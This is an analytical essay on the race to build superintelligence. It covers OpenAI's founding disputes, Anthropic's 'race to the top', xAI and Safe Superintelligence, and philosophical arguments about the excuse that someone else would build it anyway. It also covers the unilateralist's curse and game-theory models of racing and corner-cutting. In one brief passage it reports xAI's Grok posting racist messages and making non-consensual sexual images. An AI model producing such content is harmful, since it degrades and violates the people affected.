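On May 18, after three weeks of testimony and about two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors decided that Musk had sued OpenAI too late. They applied a three-year time limit and didn't rule on whether OpenAI had violated its original nonprofit structure (Goldman, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). The jury was advisory, but the judge adopted its verdict and dismissed Musk's claims (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). Musk said he would appeal.

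### Why influence required so much computing power

In *An Alien Mind* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, now OpenAI's chief scientist, explains why the company competed to build AI instead of trying to influence it in other ways. He recalls that around 2017 several research projects kept improving as they used more computing power, so OpenAI sought much more of it than it had planned. He writes that the company saw no other way to stay "at the frontier of AI research" and have a say in how AGI affected the world.

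Sutskever's emails confirm that OpenAI changed its mind about computing power in 2017. In June he explained that researchers could now combine hundreds of chips to run one large experiment quickly. Earlier, a big cluster of chips had only let Google run more experiments at once, so a university laboratory could still compete. In July he estimated that Google Brain, one of Google's laboratories, had around 100,000 of these chips. OpenAI had 600 and wanted 5,000. He thought building AGI would ultimately take less than $10 billion of hardware. OpenAI raised about twelve times that amount in its March 2026 funding round alone.

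But Sutskever was also thinking about winning. He wrote that to build safe AGI, OpenAI must have "the best AI results each year" and "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage". Pachocki's version, written nine years later, sounds more modest, because a company doesn't need an overwhelming advantage to be at the frontier and have a say.

Pachocki now applies the same reasoning to recursive self-improvement. OpenAI is concentrating on automating AI research because he believes this is the only way for it to stay at the frontier. He also says that greatly accelerating this research isn't necessarily what researchers should do collectively, and he hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common. These views are consistent because the first is about what one company must do while the others continue.

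Used this way, the claim that a company must be at the frontier to have influence sets no limit on what the company must do to stay there. In 2017 staying there meant raising billions of dollars, and in 2026 it means building the technology that Pachocki fears nobody is prepared for. The claim is also incomplete, because matching Google's computers gets a company to the frontier but doesn't mean it can change what Google does there.

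### Anthropic and the "race to the top"

Dario Amodei led much of the research behind OpenAI's early language models. He left with his sister Daniela and several colleagues around the end of 2020, and they founded Anthropic soon afterwards. No lawsuit has made their emails public, so the public knows much less about this split. Amodei has since said that the leaders of an AI company must be trustworthy and sincere, and people generally took this as a criticism of Altman.

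Anthropic's answer to the influence question was the "race to the top". *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes three ways this could work. Rivals can adopt safety methods that Anthropic publishes. They may also copy its practices to attract the best staff. Finally, Anthropic's detailed published analyses of risks can help the public oversee the whole industry.

Amodei gives recruitment as an example. When candidates join because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few candidates have done so, he writes, other companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in the practice. He thinks customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

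This could plausibly spread practices that recruits care about and that rivals can adopt without giving up much. It is less likely to spread a practice that would make a rival lose its lead, such as delaying a model for a year, because the rival would lose customers and perhaps staff. Amodei also relies on his own observation of companies that had other reasons to change.

Amodei denies that the race to the top means rushing to build a safe AI before someone else builds an unsafe one. But he admits to a "real tension", because the leading company can do more to raise other companies' standards, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". He thinks Anthropic's record supports the strategy despite its many mistakes in handling this tension, because the company has several times given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission.

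Anthropic was more willing to stay behind at first. It trained an early version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research for almost a year before releasing it. By then, OpenAI had launched ChatGPT. By 2026 Anthropic was one of the leaders. Amodei could say that it now has the influence it was founded to gain, but it is also accelerating AI development more, which he admits comes with being ahead.

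### xAI and Safe Superintelligence

Musk had hoped OpenAI would be a counterweight to Google, but he came to see it as a closed, profit-seeking company under Microsoft's influence. He started xAI in March 2023, the same month he signed an open letter asking all laboratories to pause training the most powerful models for six months. He promised an AI that would seek the truth and try to understand the universe. Hagy (2023), reporting on the launch that July, described Musk and Altman as racing each other to build a superintelligence.

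Musk expected a truth-seeking AI to be safer because it would find humanity interesting and want to preserve it. The behavior of xAI's chatbot, Grok, has done little to support this theory. Axios notes that Grok has posted racist messages and created sexual images of adults without their consent. Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, has since bought xAI. Musk had warned against profit and concentrated control, but he now runs a for-profit AI developer inside a larger company that he controls.

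Sutskever joined the board members who fired Altman in November 2023, then changed his mind and supported his return. He left OpenAI in May 2024 and founded Safe Superintelligence the next month with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. They promised that their first product would be a safe superintelligence, so that they would not have to rush out other products to make money. They also planned to advance AI's capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead of them.

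By April 2025 Safe Superintelligence's founders had raised billions without releasing a product, and investors valued the company at $32 billion. But those investors presumably expect a return eventually, and in November 2025 Sutskever said he might release powerful AI gradually after all, partly because people need to see it to understand it.

### The national version

Company leaders also apply the belief to countries, arguing that democracies must build powerful AI before authoritarian states do. OpenAI's founders were already discussing China in July 2017, when Musk forwarded a news article about the country's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. He wrote that the Chinese would "do whatever it takes to obtain what we develop" and that this might be another reason to change course. Brockman agreed, and proposed that OpenAI become a for-profit company in 2018 and a government project at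 some later date.

Musk was worried about theft here, which is a reason for better security more than for speed. Six months later, Brockman wanted OpenAI to communicate a "better red than dead" outlook, a Cold War slogan for people who would rather live under communism than die in a nuclear war. He meant that OpenAI would rather lose a close race to build AGI than destroy the world.

Leaders of AI companies made the national argument much more publicly in 2024, the year of Aschenbrenner's essay. In July, Altman wrote that the world had to choose between a democratic and an authoritarian vision of AI. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei proposed that a coalition of democracies gain a lead by building quickly and denying its adversaries chips, then offer to share the benefits. In December, OpenAI told Musk that it was "critical for the U.S. to remain the global leader in AI" and that he should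 compete in the marketplace instead of the courtroom.

In his November 2026 essay, Amodei still gives this argument as one of three reasons against stopping or pausing AI development. The other two are the benefits of AI and his belief that people can build it safely. He also wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while restricting China's access to chips, as part of a plan to slow frontier AI development.

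This claim has more public evidence behind it than any company's claim about itself. Voters can replace a democratic government and courts can restrain it, but the Chinese Communist Party allows neither. An authoritarian government with an obedient superintelligence might never lose power. However, voters don't elect the leaders of OpenAI or Anthropic, so a victory for an American company would be a victory for democracy only if the government could control the company afterwards.

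The national argument also makes the companies' distrust of each other look less important. Google is an American company, so on this view it would have been an acceptable developer of superintelligence in 2015. Someone who mainly wants democracies to get there first has little reason to start another American company unless the existing ones are too slow or too careless.

### Competitors founded to correct competitors

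OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were each founded to do better than a rival. Each became another competitor at the frontier because its founders thought they had to match the leader to have any influence. Matching the leader took billions of dollars, and most of the people who could provide that much were investors who wanted a return. Each new company then came under the same pressures as its rival, and some of its staff began to think they could do better elsewhere.

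The founders can answer that they partly intended to add competitors. In his draft reply to *Wired*, Brockman wrote that if many AI agents had about the same capabilities, they could keep any one bad actor in check. By this reasoning, someone whose greatest fear is that Google or Musk will become a dictator would prefer five strong companies to one.

But the founders also feared that people would lose control of AI, and adding competitors doesn't reduce that risk in the same way. Each new company is another group that could make a fatal mistake, and it gives the others a reason to hurry. In *Isn’t this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*, part of the online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares say they told Altman and Musk before OpenAI existed that starting it seemed foolish and likely to increase the danger. They say they also advised Amodei, before he joined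 OpenAI, against scaling AI up. These are later recollections, but the January 2016 email to Musk shows that at least one person gave him a similar warning at the time.

Amodei replies that the danger depends on how developers build AI and how societies govern it. He thinks a careful company can make the total risk lower than it would be without that company, even if it speeds up the field somewhat. That requires its good influence on rivals to outweigh the extra haste, which is hard to measure. He also writes that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. Its leaders would have to reach that conclusion while running one of the most valuable companies in the world, and Brockman and Sutskever had already found in 2017 that the prospect of money two or three years away was affecting their judgment.

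## Testing the claim that someone else would do it anyway

Amodei believes that the world is safer with Anthropic than without it. Many people in AI rely on a simpler argument, the replacement argument, which says that if they don't do the work, someone else will, so their doing it makes little difference. As Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023, he told The New York Times (2023) that part of him regretted his life's work, and that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse: If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have".

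A commenter on *Geoff Hinton Quits Google* objected that Hinton is one of the few people who can't say someone else would have done it anyway. He worked on neural networks for decades while most researchers ignored them. Somebody else would probably have made his discoveries eventually, but perhaps years later. The excuse is more plausible for an engineer who takes a job that hundreds of other qualified people want.

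### The weapons scientist

The philosopher Jonathan Glover (1975), in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*, discussed a scientist who develops chemical and biological weapons. The scientist admits that it would be better if nobody did this research, but points out, correctly, that somebody else will take the job if he refuses. Glover noticed that contract killers and torturers could defend themselves in the same way, since somebody else is always willing to do their work. Yet he found the argument hard to refute for people who, like him, judge actions by their consequences.

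Glover first separated the claim that someone else would do it anyway from the claim that one person makes only a small difference. Imagine that 100 bandits raid a village and each steals one villager's lunch of 100 beans. The next week they feel guilty, so each bandit instead takes a single bean from each of the 100 bowls. Nobody can notice the loss of one bean, but the whole village goes hungry again. He concluded that when harm comes in degrees, each person who contributes is responsible for a fraction of it.

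The danger from AI depends partly on how fast it advances, because faster progress leaves less time for safety research. If 2,000 researchers together bring superintelligence forward by two years, each researcher's share is less than nine hours. But if losing those two years raises the chance of extinction by one percentage point, the expected toll among 8 billion people is 80 million deaths, or 40,000 per researcher. These figures are invented, but they show why "I'm only one of thousands" is a poor excuse when so many lives are at stake.

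The weapons scientist has a better excuse, because the harm would be the same if someone else took his place. Asking "What if everyone did that?" doesn't defeat this excuse. The philosopher David Lyons pointed out that a fair version of the question must describe the whole situation, by asking what would happen if everyone took such a job whenever an equally able person would otherwise take it. The harm would still be the same.

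Glover thought it more promising to look for side effects. A scientist who refuses the job can do more useful research and can campaign against weapons without looking like a hypocrite. His refusal may also make weapons research slightly less respectable, whereas an applicant who lost the job to him would probably just complain about the job market. If he takes the job and deliberately works slowly, he has to deceive his colleagues every day, and that dishonesty may spread to the rest of his life.

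Small effects can also grow when one person's choice leads others to do the same, as when people sell a currency because others are selling it. Glover called this a spiral. If a few respected researchers refuse to join AI companies, others may find it easier to refuse. Researchers who join can start the opposite spiral by making a company look like the natural place to work for people who care about safety.

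Glover conceded that side effects won't always be enough reason to refuse a job. A scientist with no influence, a large family and hardly any chance of other work might be right to accept. Few people with an offer from a frontier AI company are in that position.

Bernard Williams (1973), in *Utilitarianism: For and Against*, described a case closer to the developers' full argument. George, a chemist with poor health and small children, can't find work. An older colleague offers to get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons, which George opposes. The colleague says the research will continue anyway, and the man next in line would pursue it with more zeal. He wants George to have the job partly because this other man alarms him.

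Williams thought that utilitarians, who aim to produce as much happiness as possible, would have to tell George to accept and would find the answer obvious. He doubted that this answer was right. In his view, people have a special responsibility for what they do themselves. If George must take a job whenever someone worse would otherwise get it, other people's ambitions determine what he does with his life. Similarly, someone who starts an AI company because a rival is reckless lets the rival decide what they work on.

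Williams also imagined a captain who will have twenty prisoners shot unless a visitor, Jim, agrees to shoot one of them. If Jim refused and the captain told him "you leave me with no alternative", Williams thought the captain would be lying, like most people who use those words. Executives who say that their rivals force them to build superintelligence also have an alternative, although they could lose their companies by taking it.

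Glover replied that someone who let nineteen more people die to preserve their own integrity would be caring too much about their own virtue. On this view, integrity matters less as the number of lives at stake grows, and when everyone's life is at stake, the main question is whether the careful company really would reduce the danger. But Williams warned that examples like his own leave out other options. An AI researcher can usually work on safety at a government institute or a nonprofit, so turning down a company doesn't mean ignoring the problem.

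### Harms that people do together

In *Reasons and Persons*, Derek Parfit (1984) imagined two people shooting a man at the same moment, when either shot alone would have killed him. It would be absurd to conclude that neither acted wrongly, even though neither made a difference given what the other did. Parfit argued that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people. On his view, the people responsible are the smallest group who could have prevented the harm by all acting differently.

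If five companies could each build a superintelligence that would kill everyone, and each would do so even if the other four stopped, no company could prevent the disaster alone, but the five could prevent it together. By Parfit's reasoning, all five would act wrongly by going ahead, and none could excuse itself by saying that the others would have done it anyway.

A careful company might compare itself to Y in another of Parfit's cases. X tricks a man into drinking poison that will soon kill him painfully. Y then saves another person's life in a way that also kills the poisoned man immediately and painlessly. Parfit thought Y was right to do this, because the man was about to die anyway and only X could have prevented that. The company's position differs from Y's because nobody has built a superintelligence yet, and the company is one of those that would have to stop to prevent one.

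Parfit added that people can do wrong even if they do the best they can individually. They should also ask whether they belong to a group that could achieve something better together, and persuade the group to do it if they can. A newly hired engineer has little chance of persuading all the frontier companies to stop, but the companies' chief executives have a much better chance, so this duty falls mainly on the executives.

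Parfit's work also shows that replaceability can be a reason not to join a company. In one of his examples, four people are enough to save a hundred trapped miners and five are available, so the fifth should go and save ten people elsewhere. Similarly, if a company already has several excellent applicants for a safety job, a researcher may do more good in a job that nobody else would fill. People who say they are replaceable tend to mention that the harm would happen without them, but the good they would do in the job would also happen without them.

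### Adding up the risk

Whether one more careful company makes the world safer depends on a sum:

change in total risk = (risk added by faster progress and stronger competition) − (risk removed by displacing less careful work, spreading safety methods and shaping rules).

If the result is negative, the company reduces the risk. The table shows the calculation for two sets of invented numbers, in percentage points.

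| Effect of the company | Hopeful numbers | Gloomy numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Faster progress | 3 months × 0.3 = +0.9 | 10 months × 0.3 = +3.0 |
| Stronger competition | +0.6 | +1.0 |
| Displacing less careful work | 25% × 10 = −2.5 | 10% × 4 = −0.4 |
| Spreading safety methods | 75% × 2 = −1.5 | 90% × 0.5 = −0.45 |
| Shaping rules | −1.0 | −0.15 |
| Change in total risk | −3.5 | +3.0 |

In the hopeful case, the company brings superintelligence forward by three months, and each lost month adds 0.3 points of risk. The company has a 25% chance of building the system that decides the outcome, and its system would be ten points less risky than a rival's. If a rival builds the deciding system instead, methods the rival learned from the company make that system two points safer. In the gloomy case, the company speeds up progress more, is less likely to build the deciding system, would make it only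 slightly safer than a rival would, and has less influence on others.

In the hopeful case, with everything else held the same, the company would make the world more dangerous if it brought superintelligence forward by more than about 15 months. With the gloomy numbers, it would leave the level of danger unchanged only if it didn't speed up progress at all.

People have measured some things relevant to the sum. Ho and colleagues, for example, estimated that the field's algorithms improve sixfold each year. But that estimate doesn't measure how much more slowly the field would have advanced without Anthropic or OpenAI. Every line of the table compares the real world with one in which the company never existed, and nobody can observe that other world. The difference in risk between a careful company's superintelligence and a careless one's is even harder to estimate, because nobody has built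 either.

Some evidence suggests that safety practices spread between companies. *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), a guide from the career advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, notes that Anthropic published a "responsible scaling policy" in 2023 and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind created similar policies over the following year. It concludes that Anthropic seems to have influenced them. The timing fits that explanation, but also Dubach's suggestion that all the companies were responding to pressure from regulators.

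Some evidence that careful entrants speed up the field comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train the model to give answers that people prefer. Researchers developed it partly as an alignment method, but it also made chatbots much easier to sell, and 80,000 Hours thinks it arguably sped up the whole field. The same research can therefore reduce some risks while adding to others by speeding up development.

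Even the sign of the first line is disputable. If research slowed while companies kept installing more chips, later progress might be more sudden, and researchers would have less time to study systems that resembled the dangerous ones but were not yet dangerous. That could make an earlier start safer. But this seems a weak reason to hurry in 2026, when companies are buying chips partly because AI research is advancing so quickly.

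### The unilateralist's curse

In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realized that splitting uranium could cause a chain reaction and a very powerful explosion. He assumed, correctly, that other scientists could discover the same thing, but at first he told nobody. When war broke out, he thought Germany was probably working on a bomb, so he confided in colleagues and prompted the British bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat.

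*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) gives Rotblat's story as a possible example of a more general problem. When several people can each do something that affects everyone, the most optimistic of them decides whether it happens, and that person is probably too optimistic.

Suppose ten people could each start a harmful project. They are all unbiased and want what is best for the world, but each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging the project worthwhile. The chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. With five people it would be 41%, and with twenty it would be 88%. For *N* people who each have a chance *p* of making the mistake, it is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ.

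Bostrom and colleagues recommend that people in this situation become more reluctant to act alone, by just enough to cancel the effect. They suggest three ways to do this:

- People can share their information and reasoning before anyone acts.
- Each person can imagine being the most optimistic of the group, and ask whether the project would still look worthwhile if everyone else had judged it harmful.
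- Everyone can follow the law or a majority vote, even if they privately disagree. The slogan for this is "comply in action, defy in thought".

They calculate how cautious people should be in a simple model where projects are as likely to be good as bad, and people's errors in judging a project's value are about as large as the real differences between projects. If only one person can act, that person should go ahead if the project looks at all beneficial. If four people can act, each should go ahead only if the project's apparent value exceeds the true value of about five-sixths of projects.

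A vote can be unfair. Bostrom and colleagues point out that some people are unable to carry out a project only because they thought it was a bad idea and so never developed the ability. A vote among frontier AI companies would leave out everyone who decided against starting one, as well as the billions of people whose lives would be at risk.

The obvious objection is that humanity owes a lot to people who acted alone. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most others with access presumably thought he shouldn't. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* also objects that people bring up the curse when they want to stop others from acting. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that the curse may have usefully offset too much deference to authority. The objection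 is much weaker for superintelligence, because people can recover from a mistaken leak but not from extinction.

The model fits AI badly in three ways. Developers' errors aren't independent, since they read the same research and hire each other's staff. If the ten people in the model always made the same mistake together, the chance that anyone went ahead would fall from 65% to 10%, but if one did, all ten would. Developers also have a lot of money at stake, while the people in the model care only about the common good. Finally, developers react to each other, so one company's decision to build can convince another that it has to build too.

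The model also assumes that it doesn't matter who carries out the project, contrary to the better-hands claim. A founder could agree that superintelligence would be harmful if an average company built it and still expect to do better. But that founder then has to judge their own trustworthiness as well as the technology, and people are rarely impartial about themselves.

The unilateralist's curse gives some support to the inevitability claim, because if enough developers decide independently, somebody is likely to go ahead. But it also gives every founder a reason to doubt their own decision to go ahead. It can undermine a pause too, because a single developer who wrongly refuses to stop can spoil an agreement that requires all of them.

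### Whether to work at an AI company

80,000 Hours sums up its advice on working at a frontier AI company as "it's complicated". It has surveyed people it regards as experts three times, and thinks some jobs in safety research, security and policy are among the best ways to reduce the danger. People in those jobs can study the most capable models and work directly with those who build them. But it thinks most jobs at these companies, including many in business and marketing, mainly speed up progress, and it generally advises against such work.

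Its advisers consider the replacement argument weak. A company usually offers a job to the person it expects to do it best, so if that person declines, somebody slightly worse probably does the work. If the work is harmful, a more capable employee does more harm. The high salaries also suggest that the companies are short of talent, in which case another recruit adds to the total work done instead of replacing someone.

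*Several promising software engineers have asked me*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that nobody should work at a frontier AI company. According to the essay, the "better me than the alternative" argument assumes that the recruit is no better than their replacement at making AI more powerful, is better at making it safe, and has no better way to help outside the company. The first two assumptions can both be true of a safety specialist, but they are an awkward combination for an ordinary engineer, who would have to be easy to replace in making AI more powerful but hard to replace in making it safe.

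The essay also casts doubt on changing a company from the inside. A new employee would have to gain influence, keep their views under pressure, push the company to act against its financial interests, and survive the backlash. Someone who hopes to warn the public might be too junior to see important evidence, and would probably get only one chance. These are good reasons to doubt that a typical recruit will change a company's direction, but they don't show that nobody inside can do useful safety research.

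Holden Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic in 2025 after years of funding AI safety work, is more optimistic. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he argues that some ways of reducing the danger are open only to a competitive frontier company, although he thinks outside groups can do just as much good. The interviewer, Robert Wiblin, says Karnofsky rejects the idea that all the companies would like to slow down but feel forced to race. If the others want to race anyway, one more competitor may not make them go much faster.

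Karnofsky also thinks companies can get large safety benefits while sacrificing very little, so their rivals will copy them. His critics worry most about problems that might not be solvable without a large sacrifice. If making a superintelligence safe requires a company to wait for years, showing rivals easier safety measures won't help much.

People can also use what they learned at a company after they leave. *What should you do next?*, by the nonprofit 80,000 Hours, tells employees of frontier companies that their influence "may disappear soon" and gives examples from OpenAI. Current employees' complaints about the company's political activities led it to make clarifications and commitments. But after leaving, Jade Leung became chief technology officer of the UK government's AI Security Institute, and Daniel Kokotajlo co-wrote the widely read forecast *AI 2027*. Their careers suggest that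 experience at a frontier company is valuable, but that people don't have to stay to have influence.

### Pay and status

People who accept the replacement argument often gain a fortune, interesting work and important colleagues. That makes it a good candidate for motivated reasoning, or believing something partly because you want it to be true. 80,000 Hours warns that some employees stay longer than they think they should because of "golden handcuffs", meaning pay that rewards them for staying, and that people's views can drift towards those of their colleagues. Until May 2024, OpenAI used financial pressure to make departing employees promise not to criticize it, so the public heard less from those who had changed their minds.

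Karnofsky's case shows how hard it can be to avoid a conflict of interest. His wife, Daniela Amodei, is Anthropic's co-founder and president, so he would have had a large financial stake in the company wherever he worked. 80,000 Hours says this made it impossible for people to see him as independent. The conflict doesn't weaken his argument about cheap safety measures.

A conflict of interest affects how much weight to give someone's opinion. Suppose an impartial expert would accept the replacement argument 90% of the time if it were sound and 20% of the time if it weren't. If you started out 50% confident that the argument was sound, that expert's support should raise your confidence to 82%. Someone with a fortune at stake might accept a sound argument just as often but an unsound one 60% of the time, in which case their support should raise your confidence only to 60%.

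By the same reasoning, what people say is stronger evidence when it goes against their own interests. Amodei had no financial reason to admit that being ahead speeds up the field. Employees who resign over safety, as Coxon did, usually give up money, though they can still be mistaken. Critics may also have motives, such as wanting approval from friends who already think the companies are reckless.

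Whether a particular company makes the world safer depends on the sum of its effects, not on why people believe it does. But someone who wants to guard against their own motives can decide before joining what evidence would make them leave, and ask a person with no stake in the company to judge whether that evidence has appeared.

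## How believing in a race can start one

Anyone who says "if we don't build it, someone else will" is predicting what other people will do. Those people are making predictions too, based partly on what they see the speaker doing. A company or government that acts on the prediction can therefore help make it come true.

Robert Merton, whom determinists often cite for his work on simultaneous discovery, described this pattern in his 1948 essay *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*. He imagined a sound bank whose customers hear a rumor that it is about to fail. They rush to withdraw their money, and because no bank keeps enough cash to repay everyone at once, it does fail. Whoever started the rumor can then claim to have been right. A self-fulfilling prophecy is a false belief that leads people to act in ways that make it true.

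A race to superintelligence could start because one country wrongly believes it is already in one. Suppose neither of two countries is racing, but officials in one come to believe the other is. They give their AI companies money and electricity, drop safety rules that would slow them down, cut off the other country's supply of chips and tell researchers to stop publishing. They may see this as self-defense. Officials in the other country see a rival that spends more, reveals less and tries to hold them back, and conclude that it is trying to win a race. They take the same steps, which seems to confirm the first country's fear.

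International relations scholars call this a security dilemma, in which each side's attempts to protect itself make the other feel less safe. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, warn that the mere possibility of one country dominating the world through AI could create such a dilemma. Secrecy makes it worse by hiding evidence that might correct one side's mistaken belief that the other is racing.

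Merton did not expect appeals to reason to stop bank runs. Runs became rare in the United States after the government began insuring deposits, because customers then lost nothing by leaving their money in the bank. Nobody can insure a country against a rival's superintelligence, and the closest substitute would be inspections that gave early warning of cheating.

### Two games

Whether a false belief can start a race depends on what each side would gain by racing. The table shows two simple games in which two sides each choose to hold back or race. The numbers stand for how good each side considers the result.

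| What the sides do | Trust dilemma | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 10 each | 10 each |
| One races alone | 7 for the racer, 0 for the other | 12 for the racer, 0 for the other |
| Both race | 4 each | 4 each |

In the trust dilemma, both sides do best if both hold back, but a side that holds back alone gets nothing. Let *q* be the chance that the other side holds back. Holding back is worth 10*q* on average, and racing is worth 7*q* + 4(1 − *q*), or 4 + 3*q*. Holding back is better only if *q* is above 4/7, or about 57%.

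Suppose each side thinks there is a 60% chance that the other will hold back. Holding back has an expected payoff of 6 and racing 5.8, so both hold back. Then an alarming intelligence report, whether true or not, lowers both estimates to 50%. Holding back is now worth 5 and racing 5.5, so both race, even though their goals haven't changed. Each gets 4 instead of the 10 it would have got if both had held back.

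In the prisoner's dilemma, racing is worth 12*q* + 4(1 − *q*), or 4 + 8*q*, which is more than the 10*q* from holding back, whatever *q* is. Each side would race even if it were certain that the other would hold back, so reassurance wouldn't prevent a race. The sides would have to change the payoffs, for example with a penalty of more than 2 for racing alone, which would turn the game into a trust dilemma.

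The games differ in whether a side would rather win alone than have nobody build superintelligence. Someone who expects the winner to gain a decisive strategic advantage and keep control of its AI will value racing alone at 12. Someone who expects the winner to lose control of a hastily built system, or a rival to attack before it is finished, will value it at 7 or less. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a superintelligence powerful enough to be worth racing for would also make the race extremely dangerous, so countries that care most about survival are in a trust dilemma.

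The payoffs change again if a race would kill both sides. Suppose a country racing alone would have time to be careful, but two countries racing each other would not. Racing alone is still worth 12 and being left behind is still worth 0, but both racing is now worth −20. Racing is better than holding back only if *q* is above 10/11, or about 91%. Believing that the other side is racing is now a reason to hold back, which is the opposite of what developers usually conclude. This version, known as chicken, has its own danger, because each side gains by convincing the other that it will race no matter what.

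Nobody would race to build superintelligence if they understood that it would kill everyone, whoever built it. But a government that thinks it can win safely will race, even if its rival sees only a trust dilemma.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, start from the prisoner's dilemma that they think advocates of racing have in mind. Each side gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the value of racing together to 1 because of the risks of catastrophe and nuclear war. They lower the value of racing alone to 3 because rivals could steal the leader's models or sabotage its data centers before it gained a decisive advantage. They conclude that racing is no longer always the better choice.

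That is true only if a country is certain that its rival will hold back, in which case racing and holding back are equally good. If there is any chance that the rival will race, racing is still better on these numbers. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum therefore also need their argument that a country's choice affects its rival's. If the rival would hold back 80% of the time when the country held back, but only 30% of the time when it raced, holding back would be worth 2.4 and racing 1.6. They don't say what a country should do if its rival is certain to race whatever the country does, because they consider that unrealistic.

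### Teams that cut corners

A developer can also stay in the race and skip some of the safety work. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this choice. Each of *n* teams has a capability, *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, *µ*. Each team chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Its score is *c* − *s*, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

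Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. When *e* is 0, a team doesn't care which team succeeds, and when *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/*µ*. Winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e*. But the team also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the cases it would have won anyway, which are one in *n*. It stops cutting when the gain equals the loss:

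*se*/*µ* = 1/*n*, so *s* = *µ*/(*en*).

If this comes to 1 or more, the team takes every precaution. Otherwise the chance of disaster is 1 − *µ*/(*en*), which rises with the number of teams and with their enmity.

The table shows the chance of disaster, calculated from the model's formulas, when *µ* is 1. At that value, a team can gain as much by dropping all its precautions as by going from the lowest capability to the highest.

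| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that, in their model, people are safest when nobody knows who is ahead, because a team that knows it is weak takes more risks to catch up. When everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader's safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1, so a leader with a close rival takes few precautions.

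This formula also suggests how much harm a false alarm could do. Suppose enmity is 1 and the leader is really 0.8 ahead. If it knows this, it chooses a safety level of 80%. If it wrongly believes it is only 0.2 ahead, it chooses 20%, and the chance of disaster rises from 20% to 80% even if the rival does nothing.

The results have exceptions. When enmity is low, it can be safer for teams to know each other's capabilities than to know only their own, as the last two rows of the table show. More teams can also be safer if each knows only its own capability and skill matters much more than risk-taking. With enmity of 0.5 and *µ* increased to 6, the chance of disaster is about 2% with two teams and 0.5% with five, because only weak teams cut corners in this case and the best of five teams is rarely weak.

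Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out a lot, including uncertainty about how safe a system really is and differences in how much teams dislike each other. The teams in the model also choose a safety level only once, and can't withdraw, sign an agreement or share a safety method. Nobody knows the real values of *µ* and *e*. The model's percentages are not forecasts, but it is useful for seeing which changes make a race more dangerous.

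In a newer model, openness slows the race instead. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, finds that AI companies would slow to the pace they would choose together if they all immediately published their discoveries about making AI more capable. None could then get ahead, so none would gain by hurrying. The two models are compatible, because knowing that a rival is close behind gives a company a reason to hurry, while sharing the research removes the lead that companies are competing for. Gan admits that real publication is slower and less complete, and that it helps foreign rivals.

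In Gan's main example, three racing companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates programming to AI that surpasses the best human experts, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If one rule bound all three, they would take 69 months, with a 4% chance. But the 18 months and the 75% are assumptions. Gan took them from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of competition in the model so that the companies would race at that speed. The more informative result is that a company slowing down alone achieves much less than the common rule would, because its rivals slow down only part of the way. Gan expects the same weakness in the White House accord that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, because it provides for safety audits but does not limit speed.

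### The German bomb and the missile gap

Scientists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and Germany had some of the world's best physicists. Albert Einstein had good reason to warn President Franklin Roosevelt the following August that a powerful new kind of bomb might be possible. But in 1942 German officials decided that a bomb would take too long to affect the war and kept their research small. The Americans didn't know this and started the Manhattan Project the same year.

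A secret American unit called Alsos followed the Allied armies across Europe to learn how close Germany was to building an atomic bomb. In November 1944 its chief scientist, Samuel Goudsmit, read papers that a leading German physicist had left in Strasbourg. He concluded that Germany had no bomb and was nowhere near building one. The last German experimental reactor, which the unit found the following April in a cave in the village of Haigerloch, had never sustained a chain reaction.

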